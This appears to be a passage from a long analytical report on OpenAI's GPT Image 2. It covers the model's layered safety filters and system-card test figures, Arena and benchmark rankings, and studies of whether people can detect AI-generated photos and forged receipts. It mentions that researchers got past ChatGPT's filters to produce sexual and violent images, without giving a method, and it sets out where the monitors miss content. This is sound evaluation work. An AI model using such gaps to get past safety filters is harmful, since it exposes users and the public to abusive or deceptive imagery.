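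If the request passes, a second model, which OpenAI calls the monitor, checks the text and any uploaded pictures. OpenAI trained the monitor to reason about its content policies, and it blocks the request if the pictures or the text violate them. Uploads became a bigger concern when image generation moved into ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Addendum to the GPT-4o system card* (2025) lists turning one image into another among the abilities that brought new risks.

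The monitor then checks the finished image before the user sees it. This check matters because the model fills in details the prompt leaves open. A request for "a battlefield after the fighting" doesn't mention wounds, but the picture may be full of them. Results also vary between attempts, so the same innocent request can succeed once and fail the next time.

Thinking mode has a further safeguard. OpenAI trained its reasoning model to turn forbidden requests into safe ones, a method it calls "Safe Completions". For example, someone who asks for a gory car crash might get a dented car with no victims. If a picture is tamer than the user wanted, a safety rule may therefore be the reason, even if the user saw no refusal.

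With Images 2.5, OpenAI added a check that analyzes the prompt and uploaded pictures together to catch malicious edits. Adding handcuffs to a photo of a mayor creates a fake arrest, even though the photo is harmless by itself and the same request would be harmless for a photo of an actor on a film set.

### The April test

For the April system card, OpenAI tested the model with 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images in every safety category it tracks. An automated grader rated each image by the consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI then worked out which of the violating images each layer of filters would have caught. Thinking mode made so few violating images in the first run that OpenAI repeated prompts to get a larger sample.

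| | Instant | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Both layers caught | 469 | 173 |
| Only the image layer caught | 129 | 184 |
| Only the prompt layer caught | 60 | 49 |
| Neither layer caught | 27 | 58 |
| Recall (share of violating images caught) | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Safe outcomes | 99.1% | 99.2% |

The rows for "both layers" and "only the image layer" come from subtracting OpenAI's published figures.

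Two layers work much better than one because they often miss different images. In Instant mode, the prompt layer alone would have missed 156 violating images and the image layer alone 87, but only 27 got past both. If their misses had been independent, about 20 would have got through.

The risk of a forbidden image reaching the user depends on how often the model makes one and how often the filters miss it:

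Instant: 685/3,112 × 27/685 = 27/3,112 = 0.87%

Thinking: 464/6,944 × 58/464 = 58/6,944 = 0.84%

Thinking mode makes far fewer violating images than Instant mode, but the filters miss a larger share of them, so about the same number get through. At the measured rates, 10,000 attempts in Instant mode would produce about 2,201 violating images, of which the filters would miss 87. The same number of attempts in Thinking mode would produce about 668, of which the filters would miss 84.

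Recall is probably lower in Thinking mode because the blatant requests that the filters catch most easily are also the easiest for the reasoning model to recognise and make safe, so harder cases make up more of what remains. The prompt layer's results fit this explanation, since it caught 77.2% of the violating images in Instant mode but only 47.8% in Thinking mode. OpenAI says that Safe Completions leave fewer violating images but doesn't say whether those images are harder to detect. In any case, the lower recall in Thinking mode doesn't mean that its filters are worse.

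### Why 99% isn't the rate for ordinary use

The 99% figures overstate how well the filters work, because they include every attempt in which the model made nothing forbidden. Without filters, Instant would have scored 78.0% and Thinking 93.3%, so recall is the better measure of the filters.

OpenAI designed the prompts, so they may not include attacks it hasn't thought of. The grader can also wrongly accept a forbidden image, in which case the test doesn't count it as a failure if the filters let the image through. The test would be especially poor at revealing the kinds of forbidden images that both the grader and the monitor tend to miss.

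OpenAI warns that the results don't represent ordinary requests. In November, it reported that people were making 4 billion images a week with its tools. How many forbidden images get through is unknown, but the number is surely far below the roughly 35 million a week that the 0.87% rate would imply, because most people aren't trying to make them. Even one in a million would be 4,000 a week.

A rate per attempt is also a poor measure of the risk from someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.87% chance of success, a hundred attempts would have a 58% chance of producing at least one forbidden image. OpenAI therefore also needs to look for patterns of misuse over time, and it says it has expanded its monitoring.

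The card doesn't give separate results for the API's less restrictive "low" moderation setting, so the 99% figures may not apply to an app that uses it.

### The September re-test

In September, OpenAI tested Images 2.0 again as a baseline for the two Images 2.5 models, Sunburst and Flare. Each prompt had one of three outcomes: the model made a safe image, the filters blocked the request, or an unsafe image got through. OpenAI broke the results down by category:

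| Category | 2.0: safe image | 2.0: blocked | 2.0: unsafe image shown | Sunburst: unsafe image shown | Flare: unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% | 0.52% | 1.04% |
| Hate | 82.7% | 16.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 81.6% | 16.5% | 1.93% | 0.64% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 76.9% | 20.5% | 2.56% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 76.2% | 22.3% | 1.51% | 1.13% | 1.13% |
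| Political | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% | 0.35% | 0.71% |
| Abuse | 75.4% | 22.0% | 2.54% | 1.69% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 87.8% | 9.8% | 2.45% | 2.86% | 3.27% |
| Other | 72.3% | 25.6% | 2.08% | 1.64% | 1.53% |
| Overall | 75.2% | 23.1% | 1.64% | 1.09% | 1.41% |

For sexual prompts, Images 2.0 made a safe image only about a tenth of the time, but the filters stopped about 98% of the rest. For prompts about wrongdoing, the filters stopped only 80% of the unsafe images. This may be because nudity is visible in the picture, while a picture that helps someone commit a crime may look ordinary.

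The overall rate of 1.64% for Images 2.0 is nearly twice April's, but that doesn't necessarily mean the filters got worse. OpenAI doesn't say that it used the same prompts or the same version of the filters. It also seems to have counted blocks differently. In April, a block counted only if the image violated policy. The September definition covers any blocked prompt, which could include some that would have produced a harmless image. OpenAI also doesn't say in the September card which mode it tested, although the 75.2% of safe images is much closer to April's figure for Instant (78.0%) than for Thinking (93.3%).

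Comparisons within the September test are fairer, but they don't show that the newer models are safer. Sunburst let through a third fewer unsafe images than Images 2.0, though none of the differences in unsafe images shown were statistically significant.

OpenAI used an exact McNemar test, which looks only at the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. If the models were equally safe, each of those prompts would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either one. When all k of them favour the same model, the probability of a result at least that lopsided is

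p = 2 × (1/2)ᵏ

With five such prompts, p is 0.063, above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and with six it is 0.031, so a category needs at least six disagreements before a difference can count as significant. The extremism percentages would fit a set of 39 prompts, in which case the fall from 2.56% to zero would come from a single image. A larger test might find a real difference between the models.

Neither card gives a separate result for images of minors, although OpenAI says it runs several evaluation systems for that category. OpenAI has since published a card for Images 2.6, which is listed on its *Deployment safety* page.

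### Biological risk

The April card also covers a risk unrelated to realism. A model that can draw an accurate, well-labelled infographic could also draw instructions for making something dangerous.

OpenAI prompted the model for images that might help a novice make dangerous substances such as biotoxins, and asked a bioweapons expert to assess the results. In "limited cases", the expert judged the images accurate enough that they could help. OpenAI didn't publish how many images the expert reviewed or how many raised concern.

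In response, OpenAI applied the safeguards it would use for a model with "high" biological capability, a level in its Preparedness Framework for severe risks. It wrote a version of its biological safety policy for images, which the monitor applies to all of the image model's inputs and outputs. OpenAI also uses other models and human reviewers to look for misuse, and suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern.

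OpenAI collected 772 images in this risk category to test the monitor. It reported that recall and precision were "comparable" to those of its filters for biological risks in text, but gave no figures. Precision here is the share of blocks that are correct. Measuring it requires some harmless images, because a monitor can't raise a false alarm if every image is dangerous. OpenAI doesn't say in the card whether the 772 included harmless images on similar subjects or it used a separate set.

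OpenAI tested Images 2.5 differently, giving the image models biology and cybersecurity questions it normally gives to language models and telling them to draw their reasoning and final answer as a picture. The graders marked only the final answer. Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the "high" level in either field, but OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

That was sensible, because the September test measures how well an image model can answer difficult questions, while the April test measures whether its pictures could help a beginner. A model might fail the September test and still draw a clear, accurate guide, especially if the user or a language model supplies the information.

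### Pictures of real people

In March 2025, OpenAI began to allow pictures of public figures unless they opted out, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI has opened the floodgates for ChatGPT to make previously banned images*.

OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025) requires explicit consent from any real person in a picture that a user edits. It also forbids making images to impersonate, harass or intimidate. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* also restricts the use of a person's likeness without consent.

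The filters can't enforce the consent rule on their own. A café owner who edits a photo of a waitress to see her in a green apron needs her permission, but the photo doesn't show whether she gave it. In ordinary cases like this, OpenAI has to rely on the user to get permission.

Rules for public figures can also produce uneven results. Columbia Journalism Review's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* describes a test in which the Tow Center, a journalism research centre, asked six image and video generators to show fifteen well-known people at a protest. ChatGPT's GPT-4o generator allowed about half of them. xAI's Grok was the most permissive, while OpenAI's video app, Sora, was highly restrictive. The test predates GPT Image 2, so the proportion may have changed, but it suggests that a refusal for one politician doesn't predict a refusal for another.

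The September card includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in its "Other" category, along with religious satire and several unrelated topics. The 2.08% rate for Images 2.0 is therefore not an estimate for deepfakes.

### Failures that outsiders found

In June 2026, researchers at Mindgard, a British AI security start-up, got ChatGPT to make sexualised images and scenes of graphic violence. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which relayed the BBC's story, reported that OpenAI said it had acted to stop this. The images presumably came from GPT Image 2, which was ChatGPT's image model at the time. The case shows that outsiders could still get past the filters two months after launch, but it gives no failure rate to compare with OpenAI's.

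In August, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American policy institute, published a brief on AI and election disinformation (Hendrix, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, 2026). According to AInauten's *Chatbots argue against election conspiracy theories, then willingly illustrate them*, the center found that major chatbots rejected false claims about elections, but image generators from the same companies produced fake evidence for those claims on request. AInauten's summary doesn't name the models, so this is only indirect evidence about GPT Image 2.

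The finding doesn't necessarily conflict with the 1.06% in OpenAI's political category. OpenAI counts violations of its own policy, and the same picture of ballots in a bin could illustrate a news story or serve as false evidence of fraud, perhaps depending only on the caption someone adds later.

If a picture shows forbidden content, that is only weak evidence that GPT Image 2 didn't make it, because the model can produce such images even if its filters stop most of them.

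### Harmless requests that the filters stop

Recall alone isn't enough to judge a filter, because a filter that blocked every request would have perfect recall. Neither card gives the share of harmless requests that OpenAI's filters block, and there doesn't seem to be a good independent estimate for GPT Image 2.

Because most requests are harmless, wrongly blocking even a small share of them could matter. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 requests are forbidden and the filters catch 96 of them. If the filters also block 1% of the harmless requests, that adds 999 blocks, so about 91% of all blocks would be mistakes. The 96% catch rate is roughly April's figure for Instant mode, but the other numbers are invented.

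The error rate probably also varies by subject. A medical illustrator or a museum with paintings of nudes is more likely than a bakery to have legitimate prompts blocked. Either can test the filters with prompts from their own work before committing to the model. If 300 typical prompts all get through, the true rate of wrongful blocks for that work is probably below 1%.

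## Reading the rankings and benchmark scores

The best-known rankings of image models rely on votes, because no checklist can settle which of two harmless pictures is better. Arena (formerly LMArena) and Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, show people pairs of pictures and ask which they prefer. Benchmarks such as Qwen-Image-Bench instead score each picture against fixed criteria. GPT Image 2 has topped all three, but by very different margins.

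### How Arena turns votes into scores

An Arena visitor enters a prompt, gets two pictures from unnamed models and picks one. Arena uses a Bradley-Terry model to estimate each image model's strength, finding the set of strengths that best explains all the votes. Ranking models by their share of votes instead would overrate any that mostly met weak opponents. LMArena, which published its ranking code, says the software also reweights votes to treat models with fewer comparisons fairly.

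In chess, where players have similar ratings, the expected result depends only on the gap between two scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(score A − score B) / 400))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, or 91%.

Arena says it multiplies the strengths by 400 and adds 1,000, which puts them in the same range as chess ratings. This doesn't quite confirm the formula, because in the same post Arena writes the probability with the sigmoid function, which uses e (about 2.718) where the chess formula uses 10. Taken literally, a 242-point lead would then mean a 65% win rate instead of 80%.

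Arena's confidence intervals can help show whether its rating formula uses base 10, as in chess, or base e. With n votes between well-matched models, a 95% interval should be roughly ±681/√n points for base 10 and ±1,568/√n for base e. In LMArena's *Text-to-Image Arena* (2025), the leading OpenAI model had 1,264 points from 8,871 votes, so the interval should be about ±7 for base 10 or ±17 for base e. The published interval was ±7, which fits the chess formula.

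Voters can also call a tie, so the result isn't purely a win rate. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena*, for example, divides its model's matches into wins, ties and losses. If a tie counts as half a win, a result of 80% could mean 75% wins, 10% ties and 15% losses.

### The 242-point lead

On launch day, Arena (2026) gave GPT Image 2 a score of 1,512 for text-to-image, 242 points ahead of Google's Nano Banana 2 with web search. This lead was the largest Arena had recorded.

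1 / (1 + 10^(−242/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.248) = 0.80

Voters would therefore choose GPT Image 2 about four times out of five against the runner-up, and more often against weaker models. Arena also put it first in both editing rankings, by smaller margins. GPT Image 1.5 held the December lead shown in the table.

| Ranking | Lead over second place | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image, December 2025 | 29 | 54% |
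| Text-to-image, April 2026 | 242 | 80% |
| Editing one image, April 2026 | 125 | 67% |
| Editing several images, April 2026 | 90 | 63% |

The launch score was provisional. TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* (2026) reports that the model had been on Arena since December under code names including Chestnut, Hazelnut and several named after types of tape. If those names belonged to different versions, OpenAI could release the one voters liked best, and its score would probably include some luck. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena updated the score on 5 May to reflect its "full user base". The entry doesn't give the new score, so the launch score of 1,512 covers the first two weeks at most.

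### From first place to fifth

GPT Image 2 most likely lost first place on Arena on 8 September, when the site added the two Images 2.5 models. Four weeks earlier, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (2026) reported that the company's model ranked second, ahead of models from Google, Meta and xAI. It didn't mention passing OpenAI, which suggests that GPT Image 2 was still first.

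On 29 November 2026, Arena ranked GPT Image 2 fifth of 88 models in its Art category. GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led with 1,422 points, followed by GPT-Image-2.6 Sunburst with 1,418. GPT Image 2 had 1,375, one point behind Microsoft's MAI-Image-2.7 and three ahead of OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2.6 Flare. Gaps that small are too small to matter. Even with a 47-point lead, the top model would be expected to beat GPT Image 2 only 57% of the time.

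GPT Image 2's April score of 1,512 covered all kinds of prompts, but its later score of 1,375 covers only art, so the 137-point difference doesn't show a decline. Arena's whole scale can also shift when it refits its rating model to new votes. Only gaps between models in the same ranking on the same day are safe to interpret.

Percentages of a score are even more misleading, because Arena adds 1,000 points to every score, which makes models look closer than they are. The same Arena page describes the best open model, Qwen-Image-2.1, as having "86% of the frontier score". That is about 1,223 against Sunburst's 1,422, and with a gap of roughly 200 points, voters would prefer Qwen-Image-2.1 only about one time in four.

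### Artificial Analysis

Artificial Analysis also ranked GPT Image 2 first, but with a much smaller lead. In the version of its *Text to Image Leaderboard* from about June, GPT Image 2 had 1,339 points from 11,488 comparisons. GPT Image 1.5 had 1,265 and Nano Banana 2 had 1,255. If the chess formula holds here, the 84-point gap to Nano Banana 2 means a win rate of 62%, compared with 80% on Arena in April.

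By about September, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT Image 2 third with a score of 1,171, behind 2.5 Sunburst (1,195) and 2.5 Flare (1,189). Its lead over Nano Banana 2 had shrunk to 47 points. The overall drop in scores probably comes from a change of scale, since the newer table fixes FLUX.2 [dev]'s score at 1,000.

The two sites now agree fairly well on the order of the models but not on the distances. This table shows how far six models were from GPT Image 2:

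| Model | Arena, Art category, 29 November | Artificial Analysis, about September |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst | +47 | +24 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 Flare | +16 | +18 |
| MAI-Image-2.6 | −42 | −23 |
| MAI-Image-2.5 | −99 | −68 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | −117 | −92 |
| Muse Image | −122 | −59 |

Every gap except Flare's is wider on Arena. Meta's Muse Image is ahead of MAI-Image-2.5 and Seedream 5.0 Pro on Artificial Analysis but behind both on Arena.

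Careless votes could explain some of the difference between the two sites' point gaps. If a fifth of all votes were random, an 80% win rate would fall to 74%, and a 242-point lead would shrink to about 182. Similarly, when Arena removed about 15% of its prompts, such as requests for a video or a CV, strong models gained points and weak ones lost them. But nobody seems to have measured how much random voting each site has, and the sites also differ in their voters, prompts and dates.

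The rankings also use different quality settings. Arena tests GPT Image 2 at medium, while Artificial Analysis tests it at high, which costs four times as much for a square picture. Despite the higher setting, the model's lead is not larger on Artificial Analysis. Neither ranking tests the low setting or ChatGPT's Thinking mode.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

Artificial Analysis gives GPT Image 2's September score as 1,171 ±9 and that of xAI's Grok Imagine Image 2.0 as 1,153 ±11. To compare two such scores, combine the intervals:

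√(9² + 11²) ≈ 14

The gap is 18, so it is probably real. Sunburst's 6-point lead over Flare isn't, because their combined interval is about 13.

These intervals only account for chance in which votes came in, not for changes in the voters, the prompts or the rules. In June, HiDream-O1-Image-1.5 was new to Artificial Analysis and level with GPT Image 1.5 in second place. By September it had fallen to 28th. It lost 245 points while GPT Image 2 lost 168, so the new scale can't explain all of the drop. Another newcomer, an "agentic" version of Nvidia's Cosmos3, went from fifth to 48th. These falls are a reason to be somewhat wary of any model's score in its first month.

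Arena also sometimes changes its rules. Since 26 October, it has counted image votes from its agent mode, and readers can filter the ranking to see those votes separately.

### Whose prompts, and whose taste?

Arena's overall score averages over whatever its visitors request, which is a very different mix from what a packaging company needs. After studying more than 4 million prompts, Arena introduced seven overlapping categories. About 43% of prompts are for photorealistic or cinematic pictures, and about 10% are for 3D work.

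A model's rank can change from one category to another. In January, GPT Image 1.5 generally led overall, but Nano Banana Pro did better at 3D. Qwen-Image-2512 was 13th overall and sixth for portraits. On 9 April 2026, less than two weeks before GPT Image 2 came out, Arena ranked a Google model first for text rendering, with 1,292 points, and OpenAI's best model third, with 1,256. For a poster designer, the text-rendering ranking is the most relevant one.

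Voters also judge by what they notice. Someone choosing between two infographics will probably pick the more attractive one without checking every number. GPT Image 2's editing results seem to reflect this. In April it led Arena's single-image editing ranking by 125 points, but it solved fewer of the reasoning problems in RISEBench++ than Nano Banana Pro did. Both results can be right, because an edit can look excellent and still show the wrong answer.

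### Qwen-Image-Bench

Fixed criteria make it easier to see what a model is good at. *LLaDA-Image* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an overall score of 64.69 for GPT Image 2 on the Chinese prompts of Qwen-Image-Bench, compared with 59.65 for GPT Image 1.5 and 54.07 for GPT Image 1. The benchmark has 1,000 prompts, with a Chinese track and an English track. The English scores are slightly higher.

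The benchmark has five dimensions:

- Quality covers realism, detail and resolution.
- Aesthetics includes composition, colour, lighting, anatomy and emotional expression.
- Alignment is how well the picture follows the prompt, including its layout.
- Real-world fidelity includes knowledge of the world, and also safety.
- Creative generation covers imaginative requests and whether the picture makes logical sense of them.

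| English track | GPT Image 2 | GPT Image 1.5 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT Image 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 59.09 | 55.78 | 54.86 | 52.50 |
| Aesthetics | 68.48 | 62.87 | 62.63 | 55.77 |
| Alignment | 65.78 | 61.39 | 61.11 | 55.35 |
| Real-world fidelity | 59.40 | 55.86 | 54.66 | 48.25 |
| Creative generation | 75.34 | 67.06 | 64.49 | 57.29 |
| Overall | 65.23 | 60.42 | 59.59 | 54.24 |
| Overall, Chinese track | 64.69 | 59.65 | 59.82 | 54.07 |

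GPT Image 2 leads in every row. It improved on GPT Image 1.5 most in creative generation (8.3 points) and least in quality (3.3 points), so it got better at working out an unusual scene more than at making the picture look real and detailed. GPT Image 1.5 is second in English, but Nano Banana 2 narrowly takes second place in Chinese. Differences of less than a point are too small to rank models by.

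These scores aren't percentages of good pictures, and no formula converts them to win rates. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), ten models score between 59.49 and 60.00 for safety and compliance, so 60 seems to be the normal mark for a picture with nothing wrong. Chen and colleagues took the other models' scores from earlier reports instead of rerunning the models, and they don't say which quality setting they used for GPT Image 2.

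The averages hide a weakness in anatomy. The benchmark's leading model, almost certainly GPT Image 2, scores 75.89 for lighting but only 20.91 for "anatomical portraiture". Both criteria belong to aesthetics, where GPT Image 2 scores 68 overall. The anatomy criterion may be harsh, since no other model listed scores above 17. Still, the anatomy score matters far more than the overall score to an illustrator who draws dancers.

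Scores on fixed criteria also depend on who applies them. Many image benchmarks use an AI judge, and one with a bias toward glossy, dramatic lighting will favour that style on every prompt, so adding more prompts won't remove the bias. A judge can also miss something obvious, as Q-Judger did with the untitled shampoo bottle.

Benchmarks also become less useful as they age. GenEval tests basic skills such as counting objects and giving them the right colours. Chen and colleagues treat it and a similar test, DPG-Bench, only as historical references, because the tests' rankings can differ a lot from people's preferences and the top models' scores are now too close together to tell the models apart.

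Developers also choose which scores to advertise. The LLaDA-Image abstract highlights Qwen-Image-Bench, where the model beat all the other open models. Five open models beat it on the English part of LongText-Bench, but that result appears only later in the paper. When a developer announces that a new model beats GPT Image 2, it's worth checking which of the usual tests are missing.

### A blind test with your own prompts

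Public rankings are good for narrowing the choice to two models. You can then choose between them by testing both on 100 prompts from your own work, in roughly the proportions you normally need. If a third of your pictures are product labels, a third of the prompts would be for product labels. At medium quality, 100 square pictures from GPT Image 2 cost about $5.

A fair comparison uses one picture per prompt from each model, made at the setting you would pay for, and includes the bad ones. It also helps to have a colleague remove the model names and shuffle which picture appears on the left. Arena found in one set of votes that people favoured the model on the left, and it now corrects for this in several of its non-image rankings.

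When you compare a pair of pictures, it helps to mark whether each one is usable before choosing the one you prefer. A usable picture has the right words and the right product shape, and you would send it to the client. If you choose by preference alone, an attractive picture with the wrong price may win.

Leaving out ties, the votes can go through the same coin-toss test that OpenAI used for its September safety comparison. The better model needs at least this many wins before the result is significant at the 5% level:

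| Clear choices | Wins needed | Share | Equivalent gap on Arena's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 | 75% | 191 points |
| 50 | 33 | 66% | 115 points |
| 100 | 61 | 61% | 78 points |
| 200 | 115 | 57.5% | 53 points |
| 400 | 221 | 55% | 37 points |

For any other number of choices n, n/2 + √n is a good approximation. Stopping as soon as one model pulls ahead makes a fluke much more likely, so it's better to choose the number of prompts before starting. Three people voting on the same 100 pairs don't provide 300 independent results, so each pair should count once, using the majority choice.

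Twenty prompts would usually be enough to detect a lead as large as the one GPT Image 2 had in April, but they would be nearly useless for detecting the 47-point gap between it and Sunburst in the Art category. A 100-prompt test would detect a gap that small only about one time in five, and a reliable test would need more than 400 prompts.

The same table works for the usable marks if you count only the prompts on which exactly one model succeeded. If the first model alone was usable on 18 prompts and the second alone on 6, the first has won 18 of 24, which is enough to meet the table's threshold. For labels, charts and other images that contain facts, I would give this result more weight than the preference vote.

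A quicker option is to vote on Artificial Analysis, which shows visitors a personal ranking after 30 votes, according to its *Text to Image Model Leaderboard*. But 30 votes spread over many models give little evidence of how any two compare. Even if all 30 compared the same pair, one model would need 21 wins for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

If neither model reaches the threshold, any difference between them was too small to detect with the number of pictures you tested. Price and speed are then reasonable ways to choose.

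## Whether people can tell the images from real ones

An image model can be good at faking photographs and poor at faking documents, or the reverse, because people judge the two differently. Light, skin and texture matter in a fake photo of a flooded street, which has to look as if a camera took it. A fake receipt has to look like a record of a payment, which depends more on wording, numbers and layout.

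OpenAI warned in its April system card that the model's "heightened realism" could, without safeguards, "allow more convincing deepfakes" of real people, places and events. It listed dense text among the model's improvements but didn't mention fake documents among the new risks.

### What changed with GPT Image 2

The model seems to have improved more at documents than at photographs. Its smallest gain over GPT Image 1.5 on Qwen-Image-Bench was in quality, the dimension that includes realism. Scores for long Chinese texts on UltraText Bench rose from very low to nearly perfect.

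The GPT-4o image generator could already make short fake documents. When it was new, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier* showed a receipt the generator had made for an invented "Decoder Bar". GPT Image 2 mostly adds longer documents and more languages.

There is less evidence on photographs. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), a paper about an automatic detector, describes GPT Image 2's pictures as having cleaner textures and fewer small flaws than those of earlier generators. The Decoder thought one of its test pictures looked much like a photograph. In TechRadar's *I spent an afternoon trying to make ChatGPT lie for me*, a reporter tried to get ChatGPT to create fake evidence and came away "more worried than I expected". These impressions don't show how often the pictures fool people who don't know where they came from.

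### Photographs

No one seems to have published a study of whether people can tell GPT Image 2's photorealistic images from real photographs. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, June 2026) is the closest, but it tested the previous model, GPT Image 1.5.

Researchers collected 200 real pictures of the kind people submit in small disputes, such as cracked screens, spoiled food and dented cars, and had six image models make a counterpart to each. Then 136 people without forensic training each judged ten real and ten fake pictures. Excluding "unsure" answers, participants were right 64.8% of the time. They spotted 93.0% of the fakes from Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus, but only 52.5% of those from GPT Image 1.5 and 48.5% of those from Nano Banana Pro.

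Participants did slightly better than guessing. They called 52.5% of the generated images fake but only 35.8% of the real photos, whereas someone guessing would call both kinds fake equally often. Averaging the 52.5% with the 64.2% of real photos they got right gives about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. They saw small pictures and couldn't zoom in, so they might do a little better with full-size files.

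People are much better at judging portraits. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested 524 people on faces from five generators. One set came from ChatGPT after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, so the GPT-4o generator probably made it. Looking at one face at a time, two groups got 75% and 82% right before any training. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 1,667 adults judged real portraits and versions made by GPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, and got 85% right. Average accuracy fell from 88.5% for people in their twenties to 65.9% for those in their sixties.

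Style probably explains much of the gap between the portraits and the dented cars. Guo and colleagues examined 100 of the ChatGPT portraits and judged more than half overly perfect. None had the malformed teeth or odd pupils that people often look for. A generated image that looks like an ordinary snapshot of a broken chair lacks the clue of excessive polish.

Images from newer models aren't necessarily harder to spot, either. In the same experiment, people did worst on faces from StyleGAN2, a 2020 model, getting about 57% right. GPT Image 2 may have a recognisable look, and its apparently low anatomy score on Qwen-Image-Bench suggests that bodies are still worth checking. But the 75–85% figure for older portraits may not apply to it.

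Training can help if it is specific to the generator. After a short video and exercises about the ChatGPT faces, participants' accuracy on single images rose from 82% to 94%. Accuracy stayed at about 75% after a general course covering all five generators. Across the whole study, 342 participants returned five months later, and their accuracy hadn't fallen significantly.

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) found a smaller improvement with harder material, including group shots and candid scenes. They gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson and tested them before and after on different pictures. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72% (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 15.4 points). Half the analysts saw the two sets of pictures in the opposite order, so an easier second set can't explain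 the gain. The analysts improved mainly on real photos, where accuracy rose by 14 points, so the lesson didn't just make them more suspicious.

However, the experiment took place in 2024 with pictures from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The lesson also taught analysts to look for malformed text and logos, but GPT Image 2 usually gets text right. The result shows that half an hour of training can work, but this lesson would probably work less well now.

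Groups of people can't reliably tell either. On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, members post pictures and videos and argue about whether AI made them. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) examines 285 posts whose submitters knew the answer and challenged others to find it. The forum's collective verdict was right 72.3% of the time, while answering "real" every time would have been right 58% of the time. Nobody recorded which generators made the fakes, but the data end in April 2026, so hardly any can have come from GPT Image 2.

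The forum called 55 real posts AI and missed only 24 fakes, and its odds of misjudging a real post grew by about 16% a month. If that continues, it will mislabel a growing share of real photos, even if the generators stop improving.

In all these tests, people knew they were looking for fakes. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, an October review by Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment in which 17 radiologists examined medical images, some of them from GPT-4o's generator. Before learning the experiment's purpose, 41% of the radiologists noticed that some images were AI-generated. Once they knew, they sorted 75% of the images correctly. People scrolling through the news get no such warning and probably miss more fakes than the participants in these studies did.

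### Receipts, statements and other records

One test of people's judgment of documents did use GPT Image 2. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports that researchers used the model to alter details such as totals and dates in more than 3,000 receipts and forms. People correctly identified the fakes 50.1% of the time. If they had to choose between the altered version and the original, they would have been right about half the time by guessing.

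The result is striking, but it covers only altered documents. Most of each one was still genuine, so people had less to notice than in a receipt the model invents from nothing. ChannelNews doesn't give the number of participants. The forgeries are also among the datasets of Scam AI, which sells fraud detection and so benefits if people find they can't spot fakes by eye.

In Tan and colleagues' study, participants caught 70.9% of the fake receipts but also rejected 51.3% of the real ones, a higher share than in any other category. If an accounts department received 1,000 receipts, 10 of them fake, staff performing at those rates would catch about 7 fakes and wrongly reject about 508 genuine receipts, so only about one in 73 rejected receipts would be fake.

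Professional experience may not help much. In October, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, gave three experienced reviewers packages of bank statements, payslips and tax forms. The reviewers didn't know that software agents had forged every file by changing the applicant's name, address and identifying numbers. They raised a concern about a real change in only 14 of their 132 judgements (10.6%).

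All 14 involved conflicting numbers, such as two different account numbers in one statement. Some reviewers also thought that a background or a row of transactions looked edited, but the genuine statements looked the same. Nobody found the forgery in any of the 31 files where the researchers' own checks found no conflicting numbers.

This study used edited PDFs, not images from GPT Image 2 or any other image model. It had only three reviewers and no genuine files, so it can't show how often they would have rejected an honest applicant. Its authors work for Scam AI. Still, the study suggests that a page's appearance is poor evidence of where it came from, and that would apply equally to a page made by GPT Image 2.

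### Documented cases since April 2026

In April, the Chinese outlets Jiemian News and ThePaper examined fabricated corporate notices, according to a review by Wu and colleagues. One was a poster announcing a false executive appointment, and another was a forged statement that a company was dissolving. Reporters at both outlets also used chat-based editing to change the portraits, names and dates on pictures of identity documents. Wu and colleagues don't name the model used to make the notices, and the notices may predate GPT Image 2, which came out on 21 April.

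Wu and colleagues describe several other cases from 2026:

- During the World Cup, the European Broadcasting Union tracked viral posts that combined synthetic pictures with false claims about the tournament.
- Chinese authorities detained someone for publishing a fake video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, although the post carried an AI label.
- In July, Google withdrew an image generator from Google Earth within a day of launching it, after misleading reconstructions spread.

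Wu and colleagues don't attribute any of these cases to GPT Image 2, and they name a generator only when their source confirms it. The Google Earth tool was Google's own, GPT Image 2 doesn't make videos, and the review doesn't identify the generator behind the World Cup pictures. With people making billions of images a week, someone has probably used GPT Image 2 to deceive, but that is a guess based on scale, not a documented case.

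### How often does anyone misuse it?

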